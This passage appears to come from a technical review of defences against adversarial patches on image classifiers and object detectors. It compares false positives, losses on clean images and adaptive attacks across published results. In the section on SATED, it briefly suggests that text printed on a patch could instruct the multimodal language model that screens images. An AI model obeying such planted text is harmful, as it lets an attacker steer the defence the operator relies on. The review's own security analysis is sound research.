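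NAPGuard, a 2024 defence that draws boxes around patches, located them far more accurately than any other defence. NutNet was average at locating them, but attacks succeeded least often against it. The table gives AP for people, averaged over the 11 object detectors, for seven of the defences. The clean figures come from the benchmark's supplement. The defence DIFFender uses a diffusion model to find patches and repaint them.

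| Defence | Clean AP | Largest clean loss with one object detector | AP under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7% | – | 30.7% |
| SAC | 92.7% | 0.0 points | 60.9% |
| NAPGuard | 92.7% | 0.1 points | 75.9% |
| PAD | 91.4% | 5.0 points | 76.1% |
| NutNet | 89.4% | 8.4 points | 76.5% |
| Jedi | 87.9% | 7.5 points | 58.9% |
| LGS | 86.6% | 9.9 points | 71.6% |
| DIFFender | 86.6% | 15.9 points | 56.2% |

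Under attack, NutNet leads NAPGuard by only 0.6 points, and NAPGuard did better with five of the 11 object detectors. NutNet's lead is larger for the worst combination of attack and object detector, where its AP was 55.8% against 46.9% for NAPGuard.

The results are also mixed across the five individual attacks that Zheng and colleagues list. Against two of them, NAPGuard was better than NutNet both at locating the patches and at protecting the object detector. Against two others, it located the patches better but protected the detector less well. Against the fifth, it located the patches much less accurately, yet its AP was slightly higher. Accurate masks seem to help, but not reliably enough for mask accuracy to replace a test of protection.

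The way IoU is calculated explains much of this. Suppose a patch on someone's coat has 10,000 pixels. One mask removes 9,000 of them and nothing else, so its IoU is 0.9, but the remaining 1,000 adversarial pixels may be enough for the attack to succeed. Another mask removes the whole patch and 30,000 pixels of the wall behind the person. Its IoU is only 0.25, yet it stops the attack and leaves the person in view.

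Zheng and colleagues recommend the average precision of the attacked object instead of IoU because it agrees closely with how well a defence stops attacks, which they measure by the attack success rate. The two measures agree partly because both depend on whether the object detector still finds the person. The result is a good reason not to judge protection by IoU, but it doesn't show whether the wall matters.

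They also suggest a way to tell from IoU scores whether a defence tends to remove background. One score, NmIoU, is the same average over images as the mIoU of Jing and colleagues. The other, SmIoU, first adds up the pixels of all images:

SmIoU = ΣT / Σ(P + G − T)

PAD's SmIoU is lower than its NmIoU, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to the large areas of background in its masks. But a defence can remove some background from every image and still have a higher SmIoU than NmIoU. Suppose two images contain patches of 5,000 and 20,000 pixels, and the defence removes each patch along with 5,000 background pixels. The IoUs are 0.5 and 0.8, so NmIoU is 0.65, while SmIoU, which pools the pixels from both images, is 25,000 / 35,000, or 0.71. NutNet also has a higher SmIoU than NmIoU in the benchmark, yet Zheng and colleagues say in their supplement that it tends to mistake background for patches.

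### How much does NutNet cost on clean images?

Published measurements of NutNet's effect on the clean score differ. With Faster R-CNN, the score fell by 0.1 points according to Jing and colleagues, 0.5 according to Lin and colleagues, and 1.4 according to Zheng and colleagues. With DETR, Jing and colleagues measured a loss of 4.0 points, while Lin and colleagues measured a gain of 6.7. Zheng and colleagues measured a loss of 6.0 points with Deformable DETR, a later variant.

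The gain is probably misleading. All five defences that Lin and colleagues tested raised DETR's clean score, including SAC, which had no effect on clean scores in the benchmark. The undefended score may have been too low for an unrelated reason. The overall loss of 0.4% that they report for NutNet also covers results ranging from the apparent gain with DETR to a loss of 1.9 points with SSD, another object detector.

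Some of the disagreement may come from the photographs, because Zheng and colleagues mixed INRIA with COCO, whose scenes are more varied. The settings could matter too, since Lin and colleagues warn that cutting the image into smaller blocks can produce more false positives. Zheng and colleagues also changed LGS itself by replacing its smoothing with the same fills they used for other defences. Its average clean loss in their benchmark was 6.1 points, whereas Jing and colleagues measured a loss of 0.7 points for LGS with Faster R-CNN.

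The benchmark also shows that a defence that lowers the clean score can lower the score under attack too. NutNet's largest clean loss was with the object detector YOLOv7, whose clean score fell from 95.6% to 87.2%. Under attack, YOLOv7 averaged 65.1% without a defence and 63.7% with NutNet.

### Which measure matters depends on the use

Zheng and colleagues ask whether the object detector still finds the person, which it can do even if a mask wrongly removes some of the background. Jing and colleagues ask whether the picture is still fit for any other use. NutNet can therefore do well on the first question and badly on the second with the same masks.

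For the camera above the pedestrian crossing, the clean score is the right measure if the system reads each frame once, acts on the people and vehicles in it, and then deletes the frame. The score has to cover vehicles as well as people, since Jedi's results on COCO show how much a person-only score can miss. If the city keeps the edited footage, or runs a second model on it to read number plates, a high person score does not show that the footage is fit for that use, so the operator needs to know what the masks cover.

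False positives can harm detection when they cover parts of the people to be detected. Wang and colleagues tested printed patches one metre from the camera and found that attacks on YOLOv4 succeeded 27.6% of the time without a defence, 15.4% with PAD and 3.6% with Jedi. They attribute PAD's poor result to masks that covered parts of the body. Zheng and colleagues saw the same problem in their phone-camera test.

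In the benchmark, NAPGuard's average AP is 0.6 points lower than NutNet's under attack but 3.3 points higher on clean images, which gives an operator who keeps the footage a reason to prefer it. But NAPGuard learned from examples of patches, and it did worse against some designs it had not been trained on. Jing and colleagues did not test it, but the benchmark's IoU scores give some indication of how much harmless content it removes. Against T-SEA patches, Zheng and colleagues measured an SmIoU of 77% for NAPGuard, so at most about a quarter of the pixels it removed were harmless. Against one of the natural-looking designs, its SmIoU was only 11%, which could come from missed patches, false positives or both.

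## How can the damage to clean images be reduced?

A better fill or training on masked images helps a model perform better when a defence has covered the wrong region. Researchers have also tried to avoid covering the wrong region, or to change it less, by testing suspicious regions before removing them, making milder edits, searching a smaller part of the image, and using a language model to judge whether a region belongs in the scene.

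### Testing a region before removing it

Digital Watermarking covers the banana in a clean photograph because the banana has the most influence on the classifier's output. *Jujutsu* (Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2023) also starts from the most influential region, but checks its effect in another image. The toaster sticker is trained to work in any scene, so the classifier should still output "toaster" when the sticker is pasted into an unrelated photograph. Pasting a piece of ordinary background into the same place should not change the output.

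The defence works in three steps.

1. It computes a saliency map, averaged over 50 noisy copies of the image, and smooths it so that one stray pixel cannot decide the result. It then draws a square around the peak, covering about 20% of the image.
2. It pastes the square into two unrelated photographs, over the area that matters least to each one's label. If both now get the same label as the original image, the defence flags the square. Otherwise it returns the original label and leaves the image alone.
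3. A generative network repaints a flagged square. If the label then changes, the defence returns the new one. If the label stays the same, the defence treats the flag as a false alarm and keeps the original answer.

The transplant test alone wrongly flagged 4.0% of clean ImageNet images and 8.8% of clean Imagenette images. The check after repainting lowered these rates to 1.7% and 0.9%. It barely reduced detection, which remained at 96.9% of attacked images on ImageNet. The defence changes its answer only when an image fails both checks, so clean accuracy on those ImageNet images can have fallen by at most 1.7 points. Digital Watermarking lost far more clean accuracy in its ImageNet tests, although these used different classifiers.

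The transplant test provides most of the protection for clean images. When Chen and colleagues left it out and repainted the square in every image, the false positive rate rose to 44%.

Small objects cause many of the remaining errors, because a complete object inside the square can change a new image's label just as a patch does. In one example the square contained a whole Chihuahua, and when the defence pasted it into a photograph of a dowitcher, a wading bird, the classifier labelled the result "Chihuahua". In photographs of faces and of places such as restaurants, the square usually holds only part of what identifies the image, and the transplant test flagged none of the clean faces and about 0.5% of the clean scenes.

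Where the square is placed also affects the false positive rate. When placed at random, it sometimes covered the main object in the other photograph, leaving the classifier little else to label. Placing it over the least important area instead reduced false positives from 2.9% to 1.55% of images.

In the remaining settings, fewer false positives meant more missed patches. With one test photograph instead of two, the defence wrongly flagged 4.8% of clean images and caught 98.8% of attacked ones. With three, it flagged 0.8% and caught 96.4%. Shrinking the square to 12% of the image reduced false positives to 0.08%, but detection fell to 91.9%. The false positive rate was higher on clean video. When the defence repainted the whole square, which the researchers had enlarged for this test, it wrongly flagged 5.5% of about 430 frames showing a mobile phone.

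Chen and colleagues describe two adaptive attacks in enough detail to repeat them. One trains the patch to maximise

log P(target label | x') − β‖M‖²

where M is the saliency map inside the patch and β sets the balance between the terms. The first term makes the patch more influential, while the second makes it look less influential, so they work against each other. Averaged over four datasets, the attack succeeded 4.9% of the time, compared with 99% on undefended models. But the calculation was so slow that the researchers averaged five noisy copies instead of 50, and one patch still took about 18 days. An attacker with more computing power might do better.

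The other attack trains the patch to keep working after partial repainting. Repainting only half of the square's pixels damages clean images less, with a false positive rate of 0.95% on ImageNet, but the attack succeeded against this setting between 28% and about 60% of the time, depending on the dataset. Repainting the whole square reduced the attack's average success rate from 48% to 22%.

Neither attack targets the transplant test, which relies on the patch working everywhere and always forcing the same label. A patch that causes errors without a fixed target label can produce different labels in different photographs and evade the test. The 44% false positive rate came from an attempt to handle such attacks. A patch trained for a single scene might also evade the test. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know the exact image in advance, but this is less safe to assume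 for a fixed camera whose view anyone can photograph.

### Changing the flagged pixels less

A false positive does less harm if the defence barely changes what it flags. Feng, Jha and Prakash (2022), in *Constraining the Attack Space of Machine Learning Models with Distribution Clamping Preprocessing*, describe an ideal version of this. Their defence f should minimise the expected value of

v(f(x + δ) − (x + δ)), subject to c(f(x)) = 0

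Here x is a natural image, δ is the attacker's change, v measures the size of the defence's edit, and c is zero only for images that resemble natural ones. The defence should make the smallest edit that turns the input back into a plausible image. A clean image is already plausible, so the ideal defence would leave it unchanged.

Nobody can write down c exactly, so Feng and colleagues use three rules of thumb. The first blacks out rectangles full of fine detail where a depth map shows no edge, and the second blacks out small windows with many saturated hues. The third, milder rule divides all possible colours into 4,096 groups and accepts only the 1,362 that occur, on average, more than once per training image. The defence changes any pixel outside the accepted groups to the nearest accepted colour.

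The researchers tested the rules with Faster R-CNN on street scenes from CARLA, a driving simulator. The colour rule changed about 4,800 natural pixels per test image, or 1% of the picture, while the two blackout rules together changed about 55. The mAP was 44.67% both with and without the defence. The share of labelled objects that the detector found with more than 50% confidence fell from 52.7% to 52.1%.

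This is weaker evidence for mild edits than it seems. The colour rule changed only 286 pixels per training image, 17 times fewer. The test images contain green screens that mark where a patch will go, and the colour of these screens may explain much of the difference. If so, many of the changed pixels were ones the object detector did not need. Feng and colleagues also did not try blacking out the same pixels, so the experiment cannot show how much it helped to edit them mildly instead.

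A mild edit also leaves an attacker more to exploit. A patch drawn entirely in accepted colours passes the colour rule unchanged. Feng and colleagues tested two adaptive attacks, one that keeps the patch within the saturation and colour limits and another, contributed by an outside evaluation team, that uses a grey patch divided by a white cross. The grey patch did more damage, lowering mAP to 38.0%, compared with 19.3% for an undefended detector under the ordinary attack. Without the colour rule, mAP was 36.7%, so the rule added only 1.3 points of protection, although it causes almost all the changes to natural pixels. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that better attacks may exist.

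*ODDR* (2023), much like *PatchBlock*, applies another mild edit, dimension reduction, to regions that stand out statistically. On a subset of the INRIA photographs, Faster R-CNN was 100% accurate without a patch and 33.33% accurate with one, and the defence raised accuracy on the patched images to 86.66%. These percentages would fit a subset of only 15 images. The 100% also appears to have been measured without the defence, in which case the test does not measure harm to clean images.

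### Searching only near the protected objects

An attacker who wants to hide a person usually puts the patch on or beside that person. APEX, the defence that Wang and colleagues propose in *Adversarial Patch EXterminator*, uses this to narrow its search for patches. It runs the object detector with a confidence threshold of 0.1 instead of the usual 0.5 to 0.7. An attack often pushes a person's score below 0.5 but seldom below 0.1, so the person usually still gets a box. APEX crops every box above the low threshold, including those with high confidence, and looks for patches inside each crop. It leaves anything outside the boxes, such as a shop window, unchanged.

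Within a crop, APEX averages two heatmaps. One measures mutual information between neighbouring areas of the blurred crop, with extra weight where entropy is high. As with PAD, the paper's explanation of this cue contradicts its formula. The other marks where the strength or direction of edges changes abruptly. APEX keeps the 15% of pixels with the highest average scores and removes any region outlined by the Segment Anything Model if those pixels cover more than 70% of it. An inpainting network called LaMa then fills the hole by continuing the surrounding structure. Wang and colleagues chose LaMa over a diffusion model partly to reduce the risk of invented content.

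Wang and colleagues also switched off parts of the system one at a time. The false positive rates below are per image, and every image contained a patch. They do not state which of their three thresholds they used for these rates.

| Version | False positives, noisy patch | False positives, natural-looking | False positives, infrared | Patches found, noisy | Patches found, natural-looking | Patches found, infrared |
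|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 5.6% | 11.5% | 19.5% | 82.4% | 67.8% | 66.4% |
| No box search | 7.9% | 15.4% | 18.3% | 75.7% | 62.7% | 62.6% |
| No edge heatmap | 24.0% | 32.8% | 35.9% | 93.7% | 76.2% | 68.2% |
| No blur heatmap | 1.3% | 6.0% | 12.6% | 61.9% | 53.6% | 60.1% |

Narrowing the search cut false positives by only 2 to 4 points on ordinary photographs and raised them by 1 point on infrared images. The edge heatmap cut them by 16 to 21 points, although APEX then missed more patches.

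The object detector still did better with the edge heatmap on. For noisy patches, mAP was 88.5% with the heatmap and 80.2% without it, even though the defence found 11 percentage points more of the patches without it. The pattern was the same for natural-looking and infrared patches, with gains of 5 and 6 points. The edge heatmap may also improve the masks in other ways, but these results are good evidence that false positives can hurt the detector more than missing some patches does.

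Wang and colleagues do not report the object detector's score on clean images with APEX on. The design suggests that any harm would fall mainly on people, because every person in a clean photograph gets a box and every box has a hottest 15%. Concentrating the search there protects background objects, such as a shop window, but could damage the person's coat or face. In a deliberately extreme test on abstract paintings with added patches, the false positive rate was 27.5%. The cubist style caused the most trouble, with errors especially on faces.

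The narrow search also misses any patch that lies outside every box, and not every person gets a box. At a threshold of 0.1, the boxes covered 96.8% of the labelled people in INRIA but only 80.9% of those in COCO.

APEX is also much slower than SAC. It took 6.9 to 9.2 seconds per image on one NVIDIA A6000, a professional graphics card, while SAC needed less than 0.3 seconds. Using eight cards reduced the average to 1.2 seconds, but the cards process different images at the same time, so each frame presumably still takes several seconds. That is acceptable for searching recorded footage but far too slow to warn a driver about someone stepping off the kerb.

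Wang and colleagues tested three adaptive attacks and published their loss functions. One is designed to reduce the number of boxes, another matches the patch's average colour and contrast to its surroundings, and the third combines them. APEX kept most of its protection against all three, but the attacks may have been weak. As printed, the box loss counts boxes above a threshold, which provides no useful gradient for a gradient-based attack to follow. The main text also describes disrupting the edge heatmap, but the printed losses contain no new term that does this. The attacks may therefore not have targeted the component that prevents most false positives.

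### Asking a language model whether the region belongs

Jing and colleagues attribute most false positives to a lack of semantic understanding. A measure of texture does not show that a busy area is a face or a shop window. SATED uses the multimodal language model Qwen2.5-VL to identify what such areas contain.

The prompt describes a patch as something small that is designed to mislead a model, is unrelated to the scene and differs from it in style. The language model first scans the image for candidates. The prompt instructs it to identify what each candidate shows and how it relates to its surroundings, and to reconsider if the two are connected, as a shop window is to a shop. The language model then outputs a written explanation and marks the patches it confirms with boxes and points, which the Segment Anything Model turns into a mask.

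To test the second look at each candidate, Jing and colleagues ran SATED with and without it.

| Patch | Images with noticeable false positives, without check | With check | Wrong share of removed pixels, without check | With check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ivysaur | 5.21% | 4.86% | 4.42% | 3.70% |
| Shaymin | 3.82% | 2.43% | 6.73% | 2.51% |
| P2 | 2.08% | 2.08% | 2.13% | 1.52% |
| P3 | 1.74% | 0.35% | 3.25% | 1.22% |

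The test set has only 288 photographs, so the large fall for P3 is probably from five images to one. For P2, the number of images did not change. Across all four patches, the check cleared about nine images out of 1,152. The fall in the share of wrongly removed pixels is more convincing, because it occurred for all four patches.

Even without the check, SATED had far fewer false positives than PAD or NutNet. Most of its advantage therefore seems to come from the first scan, whose prompt already mentions meaning and style. Jing and colleagues do not report how many patches each version found, so the check may also have removed some correct detections.

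On clean images, SATED changed mAP by −0.1 points with Faster R-CNN, −0.3 with DETR and +0.5 with YOLOv8n. As explained earlier, these small changes do not show how much of each clean image SATED removed. There is some further support from APRICOT, a set of photographs of printed patches in real scenes, where at most 1% of the removed pixels were harmless in 89.1% of the images.

Jing and colleagues give no running time, but each image has to pass through a language model, a segmentation model and a large image generator. In a single sentence, they report that an adaptive attack they designed had almost no effect, but they give neither the method nor a score. It is therefore unclear whether they tried the obvious approaches, such as printing instructions to the language model on the patch or disguising the patch as something that belongs in the scene.

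### Posters, printed shirts and patches that fit the scene

All of these defences assume that harmless content differs from a patch in some way that the attacker cannot easily copy. Many things on ordinary streets test this assumption. SATED's prompt describes a patch as small, unrelated to the scene and different in style, which also describes a band's sticker on a lamp post or a cartoon flower on a child's shirt. One of SATED's printed explanations justifies removing real patches because they are colourful, look artificial and sit on people. The same reasoning would remove the flower. The second look might save it, since people do wear such shirts, but the published results do not report these cases separately.

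A printed shirt would usually pass the transplant test in *Jujutsu*, because a floral pattern rarely decides the label of a whole photograph. A large poster of a dog might fail it. If the classifier labels a street "dog" because of the poster, it will probably give other photographs the same label when the poster is pasted into them, and the defence will then repaint the poster.

Wang and colleagues had volunteers wear a printed patch on black, striped and checked clothes. Attacks on the protected detector succeeded 4.0%, 6.3% and 7.0% of the time, respectively, compared with 1.9% in the standard hallway test at three metres, so patterned clothes may make the patch harder to remove. But this experiment only measured whether the patch still hid the person. Testing whether APEX damages the clothes in the image would require showing the camera the same volunteers without a patch.

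Attackers can exploit the same overlap by designing a patch that looks like part of the scene. APEX found 75% to 82% of noisy patches but only 62% to 71% of natural-looking ones. SATED missed about 15% of the Flower patches and a larger share of the Ivysaur ones. These designs are still easy for a check on meaning to catch, because a flower pasted across a pedestrian looks out of place. The language model would be more likely to leave a patch in the image if it were drawn as a shirt logo or as an advertisement on the side of a bus. Such a disguise restricts the attacker's choice of pixels and may weaken the attack, but none of these studies measured by how much.

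A patch disguised as a logo still has to make the model predict the attacker's label, so disguise helps less against a test of behaviour than against a test of appearance. A defence could therefore remove only regions that look out of place and also make the model predict the same label when pasted into other images. As an invented example, suppose each test catches 90% of patches and wrongly flags 5% of clean regions, and their errors are independent. Requiring both would reduce false positives to 0.25% of clean regions, but also reduce the share of patches caught to 81%. Real errors would overlap, since a bright picture of a dog on a wall could be flagged by both tests.

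## What do published evaluations report about losses and gains?

Anyone choosing between these defences has to rely mostly on their developers' published scores. The table gives results from one test for each of seven defences, measured as accuracy for classifiers and average precision for object detectors.

| Defence | Task, data and protected model | Clean, without defence | Clean, with defence | Attacked, without defence | Attacked, with defence | Adaptive attack? |
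|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGS | Classification, ImageNet, Inception v3 | 75.6% | 71.1% | 11.0% | 70.9% | No |
| SAC | Object detection, COCO, Faster R-CNN | 49.0% | 49.0% | 14.4% | 45.0% | Not stated |
| *PatchZero* | Classification, ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 81.6% | 81.5% | 14.4% | 55.5% | Yes |
| PAD | Person detection, INRIA, Faster R-CNN | 96.1% | 96.1% | 50.4% | 84.6% | No |
| *PatchBlock* | Classification, ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 79.5% | Not reported | 3.0% | 68.7% | No |
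| Jedi | Person detection, INRIA, Faster R-CNN | 96.1% | 96.0% | 50.4% | 61.4% | No |
| NutNet | Person detection, INRIA and COCO, 11 object detectors | 92.7% | 89.4% | 30.7% | 76.5% | No |

Naseer and colleagues tested LGS at its strongest setting, with patches covering about 2% of each image. Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021), in *Segment and Complete*, tested SAC with patches of 100 by 100 pixels. They report a gain of 30.6 points over the undefended object detector, which implies that the undefended detector scored 14.4%. The match with the *PatchZero* row is a coincidence. They do not say alongside this result whether the attack was adaptive. The PAD row is for a printable patch called OBJ.

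The rows for Jedi and NutNet come from other teams' tests. Jing and colleagues ran Jedi on the same photographs and patch as their own defence, PAD. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* reports that, in its developers' main results, Jedi found 90% of patches on average and recovered up to 94% of successful attacks, but neither figure measures performance on clean images. The NutNet row is the average from the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, because the clean scores from NutNet's developers include the doubtful gain with DETR. Zheng and colleagues tested every defence against the same patches, so none of the patches targeted NutNet in particular.

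Only the PAD and Jedi rows are directly comparable, because they use the same photographs, object detector and patch. SAC's 49.0% on COCO and PAD's 96.1% on INRIA are both average precision, but COCO has 80 kinds of object and the INRIA test has one. Three rows use ImageNet, but with different classifiers, patches and samples. Naseer and colleagues put their patches near the border of each image, whereas Xu and colleagues placed theirs at random, sometimes covering the main object. *PatchBlock* used random samples of 1,000 images instead of all 50,000.

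Published scores for LGS vary widely between tests. Against attacks not adapted to the defence, its accuracy on ImageNet is 53.9% according to *PatchBlock*, 70.9% in the table above, 78% in a test by Chiang and colleagues, and 90.5% in a further test by Naseer and colleagues. They ran that last test on 1,000 images that the undefended classifier had labelled "toaster" with at least 90% confidence, so the classifier's accuracy without LGS was 0% by construction.

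The last column of the table matters most because the ImageNet attacked scores come from different kinds of attack. LGS is 15 points above *PatchZero* in the table, but the *PatchZero* figure comes from an adaptive attack, and LGS scores far below 55.5% against an attack of that kind.

### What "little degradation" covers

Xu and colleagues claim "little degradation in benign performance" for *PatchZero*, which lost between 0 and 0.8 points in their tests. Naseer and colleagues describe a 4.6-point drop for LGS as "minimal". LGS raised Inception v3's error rate on clean images from 24.4% to 29.0%, adding almost one error for every five the undefended classifier made. On ImageNet, *PatchZero* added fewer than one error for every hundred existing errors.

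*PatchBlock* also claims minimal loss of clean accuracy, but it does not report accuracy on clean images with the defence switched on. It reports accuracy on clean images without the defence, and on attacked images with and without it. With ResNet-50, accuracy was 10.8 points lower on attacked images with the defence than on clean images without it. That gap may come partly from remnants of the patch, partly from the patch hiding parts of the object, and partly from the defence altering harmless content. Only the last of these would affect clean images, and the published scores do not separate it from the others. At the reported speed of 0.074 seconds per image on a laptop, the defence could process the 1,000 clean images needed for the missing test in 74 seconds.

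### *PatchZero* on four datasets

Xu and colleagues tested *PatchZero* on more kinds of data than most developers do. They used ImageNet, aerial photographs (RESISC-45), an object detection dataset (PASCAL VOC) and short videos of people doing things such as drumming or playing the flute (UCF101). The table gives AP for PASCAL VOC and accuracy for the others.

| Data | Clean, undefended | Clean, defended | Attacked, undefended | Attacked, defended, ordinary attack | Attacked, defended, adaptive attack |
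|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 2% patches | 81.6% | 81.5% | 14.4% | 75.6% | 55.5% |
| RESISC-45, 9% patches | 92.9% | 92.9% | 3.0% | 87.5% | 81.2% |
| PASCAL VOC, 120 × 120 pixels | 49.2% | 48.4% | 6.5% | 41.5% | 35.1% |
| UCF101, 10% patches | 94.6% | 94.6% | 4.0% | – | 82.7% |

The clean loss was largest on PASCAL VOC, at 0.8 points. When a detection had to overlap the labelled object by only half, the loss was 1.1 points, from 76.4% to 75.3%. The loss may be larger for object detection because a detector must find and box every object in the scene, while a classifier needs only one label. Xu and colleagues do not say which objects the defended detector missed.

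On ImageNet, the loss of 0.15 points is about 75 images out of 50,000. Some of this loss may be noise. When Xu and colleagues used the true patch outlines as masks, which are empty on clean images, accuracy still fell by 0.02 points, or about ten images.

The lack of any loss on UCF101 is limited evidence, because the test used only 202 videos and each one changes the score by about half a percentage point. Even if *PatchZero* made no correct answer wrong in this sample, the true rate of such errors could be as high as about 1.5% (at 95% confidence). The score would also stay the same if *PatchZero* made one correct answer wrong and one wrong answer correct.

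On RESISC-45, the patch detector falsely flagged about 5 in every million clean pixels, or one pixel in every three 256-by-256 images. This is an excellent result, but it comes from a dataset where the clean score did not change. Xu and colleagues do not report the false positive rate for PASCAL VOC, where the clean score fell and the rate would help to explain why.

### Did the second stage of training cost anything?

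Xu and colleagues trained the patch detector in two stages. They first mixed clean images with patches designed to fool only the protected model. Then, at every training step, they generated new patches designed to fool both the protected model and the current patch detector. They did not start with these patches because an untrained patch detector would give the attack misleading gradients.

Stage two could plausibly increase false positives, because it teaches the patch detector to flag less obvious patches. The published results may not show whether it does. Xu and colleagues report clean scores for *PatchZero* in two rows, which are 81.47% and 81.48% on ImageNet and identical on RESISC-45 and PASCAL VOC, but the rows are labelled by attack, not by stage of training. They remark elsewhere in the paper that the main ImageNet results came from models trained on adaptive patches. If so, both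 rows describe a patch detector that had already been through stage two, and there is no clean score from before it.

In a separate ImageNet test, Xu and colleagues trained patch detectors only on patches made without accounting for the defence. Against one ordinary attack, the system reached 81.1% accuracy, close to the 81.4% it reached with perfect masks. The models in the main results reached 75.6% against the same type of attack. Stage two of training therefore seems to have lowered protection against ordinary patches by about 5 points while improving it against adaptive ones, although other differences between the two tests could contribute.

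*PatchZero* reduced accuracy on clean images less than the alternatives in the same tests. On ImageNet, clean accuracy fell by 1.1 points with *PatchCleanser* and by 21.2 with *PatchGuard*. On RESISC-45, retraining the classifier on attacked images lowered clean accuracy by 9 points. But under the adaptive attack, *PatchZero*'s accuracy fell to 55.5%, below the 64.3% that *PatchCleanser* reached under an ordinary attack. Xu and colleagues did not run an adaptive attack on *PatchCleanser*, because they found no easy way to design one.

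Some of their attacks were also weaker than the usual definition of an adversarial patch allows. On PASCAL VOC, they capped the change to each pixel at a strength of 0.3, compared with 1.0 in their main ImageNet attack. An attacker who can print anything on a sticker has no such cap, so 35.1% may be optimistic.

### The same clean score, very different protection

Conditions vary less in the tests that Jing and colleagues ran for PAD than in the table of seven defences. Jing and colleagues tested every defence on the same 288 INRIA photographs. The results below are for Faster R-CNN. DPatch is a noisy square in the top left corner of the photograph. OBJ, a printable patch, and P2, a natural-looking one, are placed on the people in it.

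| Defence | Clean | DPatch, 100 × 100 pixels | OBJ | P2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 3.8% | 50.4% | 74.3% |
| LGS | 96.0% | 96.1% | 75.3% | 73.7% |
| SAC | 96.1% | 96.2% | 80.7% | 74.0% |
| Jedi | 96.0% | 94.2% | 61.4% | 75.8% |
| PAD | 96.1% | 96.3% | 84.6% | 87.8% |

The clean scores lie within 0.2 points of each other, but the gain under attack depends heavily on the patch. SAC gained 92 points against DPatch and lost 0.3 against P2, which it never located. A summary that reports only one attacked score can therefore make the same defence look almost perfect or useless. DPatch is also an easy case for a defence that removes regions, because the patch sits in the corner of the image and covers no people.

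With other object detectors, some defences made results on attacked images worse. LGS lowered YOLOv5s's score from 28.5% to 18.2% on images with the OBJ patch, and Jedi lowered YOLOv3's score from 78.8% to 59.8% on images with a similar printable patch. In both cases the defence slightly raised the score on clean images, so testing on clean images alone would not have revealed the problem. If a defence misses the patch and covers part of a person instead, it can make detection worse than the attack alone would.

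A gain can also have little to do with removing the patch. With a smaller DPatch of 75 by 75 pixels, Jedi raised Faster R-CNN's score from 52.5% to 94.2%, although it covered at least half of the patch in only 9% of the images. Covering a small part of the patch may have been enough, or the gain may instead have come from resizing. On APRICOT, a set of photographs of printed patches, Jing and colleagues found that Jedi failed to locate the patches but still weakened the attack because its autoencoder resizes the image. If resizing explains the DPatch result, an attacker could prepare for it by training the patch at several sizes.

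### The 2020 re-test of LGS and DW

Chiang and colleagues tested what happens when the attacker knows that a defence is in place. They used the same classifiers as the original papers, Inception v3 for LGS and VGG19 for Digital Watermarking (DW), and first roughly reproduced the published results. They then changed only how they designed the patches, so that each one had to work after the defence had processed the image. The table gives accuracy on attacked ImageNet images.

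| Defence | Attack takes the defence into account? | 42 × 42 pixels | 52 × 52 pixels | 60 × 60 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGS | No | 78% | 75% | 71% |
| LGS | Yes | 14% | 5% | 3% |
| DW | No | 56% | 49% | 45% |
| DW | Yes | 13% | 8% | 5% |

LGS lost 64 points with the smallest patch and 68 with the largest, even though Chiang and colleagues used only patches in the corners of the image, the weaker of the two settings they considered.

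Clean accuracy doesn't depend on how an attacker designs a patch, so the losses on clean images are the same when the attacker knows about the defence. LGS at its strongest setting loses 4.6 points. Against an informed attacker, the defended classifier is 14% accurate, compared with the 11% that Naseer and colleagues measured with no defence. The comparison is rough, because the two teams probably used different selections of images. The 78% in the table is higher than the accuracy of an undefended Inception v3 on the full set of clean images, which suggests that Chiang and colleagues started from images that were easier to classify. DW loses more accuracy on clean images than LGS and does about as badly against an informed attacker.

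Naseer and colleagues had already tested LGS against an adaptive attack on 1,000 images. The attack forced its chosen label 88% of the time without a defence, 18% with LGS and 25.6% with DW. To calculate how to change the patch, they assumed that the defence returns roughly the image it receives. This is a poor assumption for LGS, which darkens a noisy patch almost to black. Chiang and colleagues included the darkening in the calculation, so their attack could search for patches that survive it. They ignored the windows and the threshold that LGS also uses, and the attack still worked.

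The two teams also measured different outcomes. An attack that fails to produce one chosen label may still produce another wrong one, so an attack success rate of 18% does not mean that the classifier was right 82% of the time. For these reasons, knowing that a defence was "tested against an adaptive attack" is of little use without knowing how the attack handled the defence.

### Adaptive tests since 2020

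Later developers knew of this result, and several tested their own defences in response. Liu and colleagues attacked the whole SAC system, including the network that outlines patches, and report that it remained more robust than the defences they compared it with. Xu and colleagues argue that this attack was weaker than their own attack on *PatchZero* because it approximated the yes-or-no decision about each pixel more crudely. They were proposing a rival defence and had not tested SAC, so their argument is a reason to repeat the test, not evidence that SAC would fail.

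SAC also has a step that anticipates such attacks. An attacker may get the network to miss part of a patch, so SAC completes the shape. For a square patch with sides of s pixels, it covers every possible square whose mask M satisfies

d(M̂, M) / s² ≤ γ

Here M̂ is the network's own mask, d is the number of pixels where the two masks differ, and γ is the tolerance. If the network's errors stay within the tolerance, one of these squares must be the true patch, so the completed mask covers the whole patch.

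To provide this guarantee, SAC also removes harmless pixels. Suppose the network outlines a patch of 100 by 100 pixels perfectly and the tolerance γ is 0.1. A square shifted sideways by 5 pixels differs from the outline on 1,000 pixels, exactly a tenth of the patch's area, so SAC covers that square too. Covering the squares shifted by 5 pixels in all four directions removes about 2,000 harmless pixels in addition to the 10,000 in the patch. To limit this, SAC starts with a low tolerance and raises it only if no square qualifies. If none qualifies at the highest tolerance, SAC assumes that there is no square patch, which may help explain why its clean mAP stayed at 49.0%.

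*PatchZero* has the clearest published results, because Xu and colleagues report scores for clean images, ordinary attacks and adaptive attacks side by side. The adaptive attack lowered its score by 20 points on ImageNet and by about 6 on RESISC-45 and PASCAL VOC. Xu and colleagues suggest that ImageNet is harder because its images are more varied. Unlike LGS and DW, *PatchZero* kept most of its advantage over no defence.

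*Jujutsu*, APEX and SATED also held up in their developers' adaptive tests, but those tests had the weaknesses described earlier.

The main text of the PAD paper contains no adaptive test. Neither does *PatchBlock*, which uses only patches from earlier work and was published in 2026, six years after Chiang and colleagues broke LGS and DW with such a test. The *PatchBlock* preprint assumed an attacker who knows the "defense strategy", whereas the published version says that the attacker knows the model's architecture and "other details". Both versions acknowledge that adaptive attackers may reduce the defence's robustness, but neither measures by how much.

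### What the evaluations leave out

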